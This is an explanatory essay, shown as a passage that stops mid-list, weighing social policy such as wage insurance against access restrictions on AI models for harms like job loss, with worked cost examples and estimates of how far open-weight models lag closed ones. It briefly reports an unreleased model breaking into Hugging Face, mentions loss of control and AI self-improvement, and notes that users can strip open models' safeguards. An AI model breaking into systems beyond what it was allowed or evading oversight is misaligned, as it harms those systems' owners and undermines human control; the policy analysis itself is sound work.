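# Social Policy or Access Restrictions: How to Handle Social Disruption from AI

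## What is the argument for social policy over access restrictions?

Artificial intelligence can harm a society in ways that no single user intends, and governments have two broad ways to respond. They can limit access to AI models, so that fewer people and firms can do harm. Or they can prepare society through measures such as income support, election law and school rules, so that the same amount of AI use does less damage. Several researchers, and the head of at least one leading AI company, think preparation is the better answer to slow and widespread harms such as job loss. They disagree about how much governments should also restrict access.

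An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on data. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) stresses that weights are hard to contain because anyone who has them can copy and share them for free. Some developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or similar service, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, and the developer can no longer control or withdraw it. An access restriction is any limit on who can use a model or obtain its weights. For example, a developer might withhold a release or admit only vetted users, and a government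 might require a licence.

Social disruption means large-scale harm to work, politics, education or personal life that comes from many uses of AI together, often lawful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar category, "systemic risks", which come from the wide deployment of capable general-purpose AI. No single employer causes mass unemployment by buying a translation tool, and each may be acting reasonably, whereas one person with an engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

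### Where policy can act on the path to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes five steps that lead from an AI system to a harm. Someone creates a capability (development), the capability becomes available to users (diffusion), and someone applies it in a way that could cause harm, whether or not they mean to (use). The initial harm is the first damaging event that follows, and the impact is the further damage it leads to.

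The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which try to trick a particular company's staff into giving up access to its systems. The initial harm occurs when an employee gives the criminal access. The impact comes later, perhaps when the criminal sells an arms maker's documents to a foreign state.

Access restrictions act just before diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues group them with changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and call them all "capability-modifying interventions". Adaptation comes later and is meant to reduce the harm from whatever capabilities exist, however far they have spread. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely by making it harder or riskier. For example, the company hides its staff's contact details, or the state threatens punishment. Defence stops the use from causing harm, for instance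 because staff have learned to spot fake emails. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. For example, the company might have planted false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot trust what the thief took.

Bernardi and colleagues work through three cases: election manipulation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They mention job loss only in passing, but the chain fits it well enough. Suppose a kitchen appliance maker pays someone $50,000 a year to translate its manuals.

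| Step | What happens | What could act just before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A company trains a model that translates manuals well | The company leaves the ability out |
| Diffusion | The appliance maker can buy access or download the weights | Access restrictions: withheld release, licensing, vetted users |
| Use | The appliance maker runs its manuals through the model | Avoidance: a law requires a qualified person to translate safety instructions |
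| Initial harm | The translator loses the job | Defence: a tax credit rewards firms that keep their staff, and the translator moves to checking the model's output |
| Impact | The translator's income falls, and savings run down | Remedy: wage insurance, income support, help in finding work |

Bernardi and colleagues note that the same events can be mapped onto the chain from use to harm to impact in several valid ways. They advise fixing the use, the harm or the impact first and placing the rest around it.

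A package of mediocre measures can also be worth having if the measures act at different steps and work independently of one another. Total damage is roughly the number of harmful uses, times the share of those uses that lead to an initial harm, times the average damage from each harm. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut their own factor by a quarter, about 42% of the damage remains (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

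The end of the chain matters most for the translator. Suppose the next job pays $35,000, which is $15,000 a year less than the old one. Wage insurance, a payment that covers part of such a loss, might make up half of it and leave the translator $7,500 a year worse off. But the impact need not be negative. Bernardi and colleagues note in a footnote that compensation could exceed a person's lost income and leave them better off, "at least financially". For the translator, any payment above $15,000 a year would do this. Losing the job would still be an initial harm, but the net effect on the translator's finances would be positive.

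The qualifier "at least financially" is a large concession. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes displaced people's need for economic support from their need for meaning, purpose and agency. He thinks meaning ultimately matters more and that policy cannot directly address it. Topping up lost salaries would also miss people who never get hired because AI does the work, such as a graduate whom the appliance maker would otherwise have taken on, because they have no lost salary to top up.

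Bernardi and colleagues compare their distinction to the one between mitigation and adaptation in climate policy. Mitigation tackles the source of the problem by reducing net carbon dioxide emissions, as an access restriction tries to do for AI. Adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that a government can do both at once, and that adaptation takes money and planning. It fails on measurement because, by their own account, AI's part in causing a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than the causes at work in climate change or smoking, so officials will find it harder to know what they are adapting to. Even with smoking, where the cause was plain, decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and measures to reduce it.

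### The argument, step by step

The case for putting social policy ahead of access restrictions has no founding text. Writers on open-source software, on AI misuse and on labour markets have each supplied parts of it. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Social disruption builds up gradually, and society can repair part of the harm.
2. Access restrictions cannot hold for long.
3. While they hold, they block good uses along with bad ones.
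4. Measures exist that reduce the harm without limiting who can use AI.
5. Therefore, for social disruption, policy should come first.

The claim that disruption is gradual draws on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect transformative economic effects to take decades, because people must first turn capabilities into products and organisations must then adopt them. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that an attacker can skip this slow process. That is a good reason to treat job loss and cyberattacks differently. Some people who favour hard limits choose their targets in a similar way. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) wants costly precautions for threats that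 stay very damaging even after society has responded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests starting with risks that have fewer feasible defences.

Not everyone expects AI's effects to arrive slowly. Amodei thinks AI may change the economy far faster than earlier technologies did. An essay on anticipatory ethics, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that new models fit into software firms already run, so a developer can reach billions of people with a routine update. Even gradual harm cannot always be repaired. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass dissatisfaction after a major labour disruption could be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

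There is stronger evidence that AI capabilities spread despite restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the price of a given level of ability falls over time. The computing behind GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million by a 2020 estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Restricted models can also leak. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week someone had leaked the weights online. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use the time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026)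 adds that restrictions without other governance push demand towards less transparent systems.

Bernardi and colleagues add a qualification: a rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will apply to more and more small developers as costs fall, but a rule that covers only the most capable models of the day may stay workable. Such a rule would still do little to prevent job loss. The appliance maker only needs a model that translates manuals well enough, so the rule delays the translator's loss only until models it doesn't cover can do that.

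The strongest part of the argument, at least for social disruption, is that access restrictions also block good uses. In the standard example, a developer that strips a model of virology knowledge that might help a bioterrorist may also hinder students and scientists who work on disease. But a company can try to tell a terrorist from a scientist and give access only to the scientist. With job displacement, there is no bad actor to screen out. When an appliance maker uses a model to translate its manual, a translator loses a job and customers get a cheap manual in their own language. Vetting users wouldn't prevent the job loss, and the only restriction that would protect the translator is one that keeps the tool from ordinary businesses.

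The argument also depends heavily on the claim that effective measures exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the general point that the same capability can fall above or below an acceptable level of risk depending on how resilient a society is when the model comes out. But the conceptual work does not establish this claim. Bernardi and colleagues say explicitly that they list measures to illustrate their framework and do not vouch for them. Only the record of actual programmes can show whether wage insurance or retraining does enough for people like the translator.

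### A strong form and a weak form

If all four claims are true, they show that restrictions are temporary and have drawbacks, and that social policy helps. They do not show that governments should give up on restrictions. The strong form of the argument, in which social policy replaces access restrictions, also requires that once the policies exist, the added benefit of a restriction never justifies its drawbacks. That is hard to defend in general. A six-month delay, for example, has some value, but only if a legislature uses the time to pass a law.

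Bernardi and colleagues make the weak form of the argument, in which social policy complements access restrictions. They call adaptation a "crucial complement" to work on capabilities. They also recommend staged release, an access restriction in which a developer makes a model available to more people in steps, because it gives society more time to adapt.

Both forms overlook the option of changing the AI itself. The essay on anticipatory ethics argues that people who foresee a harm should use that foresight to shape the technology, including which products companies build. It cites biased decision-making software as a case where early warnings reduced the damage. A company could, for example, use the same model to build a translation tool that helps professionals work faster or one that works without them. Companies make such choices at the development step of the chain, so these choices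 are neither social policy nor access restrictions.

### Who holds it

Howard comes closest to the strong form. In 2023 he responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and licensing for the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so ensuring safety would mean denying people direct access to it. A few companies would then hold the full models while everyone else made do with a narrow service, and that imbalance of power frightened him more than misuse did. He proposed regulating use instead of development, through rules for high-risk applications, liability for people who do harm, and disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. This is still a good argument against licensing, but his proposal would do very little for the translator, because the appliance maker has done nothing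 it could be held liable for.

Other versions of the argument combine wide access with stronger institutions. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes hardening the world against AI catastrophes, getting AI into the hands of ordinary people, and strengthening democratic institutions for the enormous disruption it expects. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin reaches a similar conclusion by considering enforcement. Koonin argues that compliance is difficult to verify, countries will follow their own interests, and the benefits of AI make lasting restraint unpopular. The paper therefore recommends shaping AI development and building resilience rather than trying to prevent development.

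Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on government intervention also comes close to the strong form, though they concede that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". They set a high bar for any measure that acts on harms which have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They are writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and part of their reasoning does not carry over to jobs. It seems unfair to burden a toolmaker for what a criminal does with the tool. But when a worker loses a job to AI, there is no criminal, and the companies that sell and use the model profit from the same use that causes the harm. This weakens the objection that restrictions burden the wrong people, though it may be a better argument for taxing those companies than for restricting them.

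They also acknowledge that a president can restrict AI companies more or less alone, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government has a poor record of delivering. Someone who shares their doubts about restrictions could still reasonably conclude that restrictions will at least be enacted, while resilience measures may not be.

Amodei makes the most direct statement about social disruption, because his essay treats the two kinds of risk differently. He wants the US government to have the power to block a model's release, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. For job displacement, which is not on the list, he proposes better official statistics, wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training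 grants and help with matching workers to jobs. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add long-term income support, perhaps funded by taxes on the relevant companies. He does not explain why he leaves displacement off the list, and he has a stake in the question, since a power to block releases on economic grounds would apply to Anthropic's own products. His employment measures are partly meant to slow job loss, so he does not treat the pace of change as fixed.

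*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation founded on a version of this argument. It charts views of AI by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organisational habit, that slow its effects. AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove those bottlenecks share a corner with critics who want to slow AI capabilities down. In the opposite corner are people who would protect existing professions and institutions by limiting the adoption of AI. The missing quadrant takes both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities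 out of most hands). They write that "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central", but they make only the weak form of the argument, since they place resilience within a broad portfolio of defences. They plan to study labour disruption but have no results yet.

Their criticism of the corner that protects existing professions also applies to part of the social policy agenda. They object to bans on AI legal advice, for example, because such bans hold back progress. Under Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, such a ban is an avoidance measure, and so is the law that reserves safety manuals for human translators. That law would protect the translator's job but deny customers the cheap manual, just as a licence on the model would.

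## Which AI risks can society defend against?

Some AI harms are easier to defend against than others, and social policy suits the easier ones. How easy a harm is to defend against depends on at least five things: how fast it arrives, whether society can reverse it, whether one actor can cause it alone, whether anyone can tell harmful use from ordinary use, and whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. These don't always go together, so a harm that arrives slowly may still be irreversible.

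### Five properties

The speed of a harm matters only relative to how quickly institutions can respond. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, whereas a bank can tighten its fraud checks much sooner. A bank would therefore have time to respond to a harm that builds over three years, but Congress might not.

Which kinds of adaptation can work depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can reverse a death, so later remedies can only limit further damage and policy has to rely on avoidance and defence. Job loss is partly reversible. A government can replace a translator's income, but a translator who leaves the trade at 55 may never get back into it.

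How much an imperfect access restriction achieves depends partly on how many actors it takes to cause the harm. Suppose ten people in the world would use a model to build a biological weapon, and each would probably succeed. If a restriction keeps out nine of them, the tenth would still probably cause a catastrophe. Job loss is closer to the sum of many employers' decisions, so a restriction that keeps out half of employers might prevent about half of the losses while it lasts. In this one respect, an imperfect restriction works better against job loss than against weapons, though it would also deny many customers cheap AI-written manuals.

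Vetting depends on telling harmful use from ordinary use. Few people have a legitimate reason to make a dangerous pathogen more infectious, so a developer can ask for credentials. Vetting software requests is harder, because an engineer who wants to fix a security flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may type the same request. Vetting cannot single out the uses that cause job loss, because they are ordinary uses.

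If a model helps defenders as much as attackers, restricting it takes a tool away from both. Wide access may then be safer, at least once defenders have had time to use it.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published the rules by which it decides which dangers need special safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

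1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
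5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

OpenAI tracks three categories on this basis: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

OpenAI doesn't apply the criteria to job loss, but doing so is a useful test of them. The causal path is plausible. If five million people each lost $40,000 a year, the annual loss would be $200 billion, which is arguably severe, although some of that money would reappear as lower prices and higher profits. The risk is also new, because the tools of 2021 could not have replaced so many people so cheaply. It is less clear that the risk can be measured, because researchers can test how well a model translates but not how many companies will drop their translators. Job loss most clearly fails the fifth criterion, since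 it builds up over time and a government can at least replace lost income.

A harm can meet that criterion by being either sudden or irreparable, so a slow harm that nobody could repair would still qualify for tracking if it met the other four. OpenAI applies this reasoning to AI self-improvement, which it tracks partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities is "potentially irremediable", even though the acceleration might injure nobody on the day it began.

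The criteria don't cover the other three properties, but OpenAI discusses some of them when describing particular risks. It warns that a novel pathogen could kill millions of people "with few available societal safeguards". On cybersecurity, it worries that automation may upset the current balance between attack and defence. Even for biology, it also plans to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, so it does not treat model safeguards as sufficient.

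OpenAI can eventually release a model that reaches one of its thresholds. The company requires safeguards before release at the "High" threshold, and also during development at the "Critical" threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, the company launched two GPT-6.2 models with the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

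In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the early evidence about Astra and after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public had no access to that model, so the break-in shows that access restrictions do not prevent harm during a developer's own testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but does not address which risks the company should track. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the same three risk categories.

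OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, adds "harmful manipulation" to the risks covered and sets a much lower bar for severity, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Job loss would still fit badly, because it doesn't come from a single incident.

### Counting the damage after society responds

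In December 2024, Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, sketched possible "tripwires" for AI. These are capabilities that should trigger demanding precautions and, if necessary, a delay in development or release. He looks for capabilities that have a plausible link to harm, require precautions that are hard to put in place, are clear enough to guide a test, and might emerge fairly soon. Without the precautions, the threat must also carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

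Those sums are lower than OpenAI's, but Karnofsky counts only the damage that would remain after society had seen the capability and taken countermeasures. In his example, if a model became very useful for large-scale fraud, the early cases might lead banks to spend more on detection, including detection that uses the same kind of AI. The potential for fraud could then fall before the total damage grew too large, in which case fraud would not need a tripwire.

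This example is an illustration and doesn't show that banks do keep up. It is most convincing where the bank bears the loss, because the bank then has a strong reason to act quickly. It is less convincing where a criminal persuades a customer to send the money willingly and the customer bears the loss.

Karnofsky's approach also means that a capability can be a tripwire in one society and not in another. He writes that "No AI risk is only about AI", and that society might reduce the danger of a novice building a biological weapon by tightly restricting key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis. Good enough social policy could therefore remove the need to restrict access to AI even for this risk, where the case for restriction is strongest, but access restrictions are necessary until those controls exist.

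In principle, he thinks the expected damage a precaution prevents should outweigh its downsides, including any delay to beneficial uses, but he doesn't do this calculation for his tripwires. He calls the list a sketch that further analysis might shorten or extend. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His six candidate tripwires cover OpenAI's three categories and add persuasion.

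### Five harms compared

The table assesses five harms against the five properties. The entries are broad judgements. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree or that the answer depends on which version of the harm is considered.

| Harm | How fast is it? | Can society reverse it? | Is one actor enough? | Can anyone tell harmful use from ordinary use? | Do defenders gain as much as attackers? |
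| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioweapons | Days to months | No | Yes | Partly, by vetting users | Probably not |
| Cyberattack | Hours to weeks | Partly, but stolen secrets stay stolen | Yes | Often not | **Disputed** |
| Fraud | Minutes for one theft, longer for a large total | Mostly, through refunds | For one theft, but probably not for severe damage | Partly, from payment patterns | Probably, if banks invest |
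| Political persuasion | Weeks to years | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | Often not | **Disputed** |
| Job loss | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | No | No | There is no attacker |

The case for access restrictions is clearest for bioweapons, because one group could cause irreversible harm and Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. It is weakest for job loss, because nobody can screen out the harmful users. The other harms are mixed, and tallying their properties would not settle them, because a single property can outweigh the rest if the possible damage is large enough.

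On cyberattacks, Karnofsky thought in 2024 that software developers might mostly use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them. But he also warned that a flood of powerful attack tools could overwhelm developers' ability to issue fixes. He cited an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya attack did $10 billion of damage, and thought tens of billions a year was plausible if such tools became common and defences couldn't compensate. Still, he considered the case for a cyber tripwire weaker than the case for some of his other tripwires.

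Astra strengthens that case, since OpenAI says the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI adds that these capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long, and that trusted defenders should have broad access to defensive tools. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the models, but the argument is reasonable. It is a stronger argument for a temporary restriction that gives defenders a head start than for a permanent one. A fix works only after it is installed, and a small hospital may take much longer to install one than a large bank.

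Karnofsky proposes a tripwire for political persuasion, while OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in 2025, saying that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". They may disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. A single wealthy campaign could use AI to swing a close election, and the result may stand for years. If opinion instead drifts because millions of people talk to chatbots, no single actor is responsible and there is time to respond. Karnofsky himself is unsure that a restriction would help, because it might leave the best tools with people willing to break the rules.

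The table's entries for job loss are disputed because people disagree about how quickly employers will adopt AI and whether demand for human work will recover. The table understates the importance of both questions, because the argument for social policy assumes that society will have time to respond and that a response will still work.

### What a delay is worth

Timing changes the value of a restriction. To use invented figures, suppose the spread of a new AI capability causes $20 billion of harm a year for five years. An available policy would cut this by 70%, to $6 billion a year, once in force.

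| When the policy takes effect | Harm before it | Harm after it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | $100 billion | None | $100 billion |
| 18 months after release | $30 billion | $21 billion | $51 billion |
| 12 months after release | $20 billion | $24 billion | $44 billion |
| On release | None | $30 billion | $30 billion |

Suppose a legislature starts work today and needs 18 months to get the policy running. If the developer releases the model today, the total harm is $51 billion. If the developer waits six months, the policy takes effect 12 months after release and the total harm is $44 billion. The net benefit of the delay is $7 billion minus the value of any good uses people missed in those six months.

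But this depends on whether the legislature uses the delay to prepare the policy. If it begins work only once the harm has appeared, the policy still arrives 18 months after release, and the delay postpones $51 billion of harm without reducing it.

The value of the delay also depends on how well the policy works. If the policy removes only 35% of the harm, the same delay is worth $3.5 billion, and if there is no policy, the delay prevents no harm. So a restriction and a policy can each make the other more useful while the policy is unfinished. Once the policy is ready, further delay has no value on these assumptions. If the legislature had started 18 months earlier, it would have saved $21 billion without restricting access to the model.

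A restriction against a sudden harm generally has to last until a defence is ready, while a restriction against a gradual harm can be useful even if it covers only part of that time. Suppose an attack does all of its $100 billion of damage on the day of release. A policy that begins afterwards saves nothing. If a defence that prevents 70% of the damage takes 18 months to develop, delaying release by 18 months saves $70 billion, but a six-month delay saves nothing because the defence is still a year away. In reality the attack might not come on the first day, so a shorter delay would have some chance of helping.

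### When a gradual harm becomes permanent

A weak point of this argument is its assumption that policy works equally well whenever it starts. Suppose the policy in the example works only if it is in force within a year of release, perhaps because the people who benefit most from AI eventually gain enough influence to block it. Starting after 18 months then achieves nothing, and the total stays at $100 billion, while starting after 12 months still reduces it to $44 billion. The same six-month delay is now worth $56 billion instead of $7 billion, even though the harm is just as gradual.

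Amodei fears a version of this danger, an economy stuck on a setting of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" that may be very hard to change. He doesn't explain in detail how or when it would get stuck, so his worry can't be tested as a forecast. But it could plausibly happen, for example because people without work can't strike and because a profession that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of experienced people. The harm would probably become harder to reverse gradually, and a sharp one-year deadline is unlikely.

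That would make the problem hard to notice in time. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Slow harms give some warning, since officials can watch employment and wages, whereas an attacker may give none. But the warning is useful only if it comes early enough and someone acts on it.

AI self-improvement could also shorten the time governments have to prepare for job losses. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement reaches the Critical threshold when models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. Companies would still need time to adopt each new model, but a government that planned for job losses over ten years might have far less time. Self-improvement therefore affects how well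 social policy can work, even though nearly everyone would address the risk itself with rules for developers.

The possibility of permanent harm therefore weakens the case for waiting. It strengthens the case for a temporary restriction, provided that governments use the time to prepare. It strengthens the case for anticipatory policy even more, because a policy already in force still applies if the restriction fails.

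### How Amodei divides the risks

Amodei's June 2026 essay addresses some AI risks through rules for developers and others through measures in the economy. Anthropic published two proposals alongside it, one on testing models and one on job displacement.

Amodei's proposed rules for developers cover the four risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, over which he would let the government block a model's release. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. He compares this with how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, strong security for model weights and prompt reports of safety incidents. He leaves room for stricter measures if AI systems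 come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", and suggests that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks.

Job loss falls under economic policy, which Amodei hopes will also give society time to work out how people can live well with less work. He accepts that measures such as wage insurance and retention tax credits may make markets less efficient, but expects AI's productivity gains to offset much of the cost. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) makes a similar division, placing the security and accountability of frontier models under "Safety", and workforce transition, education and deepfakes under "AI resilience in a changing world".

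The five properties explain much but not all of Amodei's division. If irreversibility alone decided which risks needed release rules, his list might also include extreme inequality and the "potentially permanent" forms of autocratic repression he warns about elsewhere in the essay. For repression, he mainly proposes limits on particular users and uses, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons within the United States and tighter rules on the bulk purchase of personal data. These limits are closer to avoidance than to release rules or economic support.

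One likely explanation is that testers can look for hacking or weapons-building ability in a model before release, while inequality and repression depend heavily on how companies and governments use the model afterwards. A power to block any model that might displace workers would also apply to almost every useful model. These are good reasons to keep job loss out of release rules. But if extreme inequality is as hard to undo as Amodei fears, long-term income support that waits for proof of permanent job loss may start too late.

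## What can restricting access achieve, and for how long?

Restricting access to an AI capability delays its spread. In late 2026, keeping a capability inside a few companies' closed models delays it by roughly three to seven months, which is how long developers of open-weight models have recently needed to catch up. For a longer delay, a government has to stop those developers from publishing their models or slow AI progress itself. Either is much harder than asking one company to hold back one model.

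### Why restrictions wear out

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says a policy can target either the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, or a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. As Bernardi and colleagues also point out, a rule aimed at the frontier only has to cover a few companies, whereas a rule aimed at a fixed level has to cover more developers every year as costs fall.

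Part of the fall in training costs comes from better software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million in computing today would cost about $17 million next year, $2.8 million the year after and under $500,000 in the third year, even if chips got no cheaper.

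Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. A high price can protect jobs in the same way as an access restriction. Suppose AI could do a $50,000-a-year job today, but only at a cost of $200,000. It would not undercut the worker until its price had fallen by three quarters, which at these rates takes seven to ten months.

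Toner uses uranium to explain why nuclear controls are a poor model for AI. If engineers kept finding ways to build a bomb from less and less uranium, inspectors could at first watch only a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of the metal. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. One is to delay wide availability, which is why she supports limited restrictions. The other is to anticipate the capability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The equivalent for job loss would be to test unreleased models on real work, such as a year's worth of an appliance maker's manuals, and give labour ministries the results.

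She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

### How long is the gap?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counts from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score on a general index of ability. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

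Other measurements differ, partly because they test different things. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones. Open models do worse on the private tests, perhaps because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Two recent estimates for cybersecurity are the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

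| Source | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
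| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open and closed models may not be wider in cybersecurity than elsewhere. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it was narrower for GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. The longer trend is clearer. In 2024, Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

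These figures may understate how long a restriction can delay wider access. Raschka starts counting when a closed model becomes public, and notes that companies may have reached the same score earlier in private. Withholding a model might also slow developers who would otherwise train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. But the delay ends permanently once a comparable open model is released, and Özcan and colleagues note that users can then cheaply remove that model's safeguards.

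How much a restriction achieves depends on which country imposes it. Kimi is Chinese, so if only American developers had never published their weights, the gap on the day Raschka measured would still have been about three months. It would have been about six months if only Chinese developers had held back, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Why job loss is a special case

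Toner writes about misuse, so extending her argument to job loss is an inference. It seems sound in the main respect, because an employer like the appliance maker needs only a fixed level of capability. Open models already provide that level for a lot of work. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. A job made up of such tasks has no buffer left, however long the gap between open and closed models is at the frontier.

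Filtering requests fails for the same reason as vetting users: the use that displaces the translator is the lawful one the customer pays for. Developers protect closed models with classifiers, programs that read each request and block the dangerous ones. A classifier might recognise a request for help with a pathogen, but a firm that has just dismissed its translator and a firm that never had one will send the same manual with the same instruction. (A filter can at least try to check a user's age, so restrictions on children raise different questions.)

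In other respects, job loss is easier to prevent with restrictions than terrorism is. Toner's uranium example depends on how hard it is to find a few criminals in hiding. Employers file tax returns, answer to inspectors and mostly obey the law, so a ban on using AI for certain work could work even if every laptop could run the model. The state would regulate employers, as it does with working hours, so the spread of the weights would matter much less. Replacing workers also takes a steady supply of computing power, whereas a single attack may need only a little.

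So people would not necessarily get around restrictions meant to protect jobs as much as they get around restrictions on weapons. The better objection is that customers lose out, and they lose more the longer a restriction lasts.

### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for lasting restrictions. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think threats can deter rival states but not terrorists, who are less predictable. They therefore propose keeping terrorists from getting the means to attack, as great powers have long tried to do with fissile material and pathogens.

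They propose to do this at three points:

- **Chips.** Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence naming each recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the records put them. Chips could also report their location, or stop working without regular authorisation.
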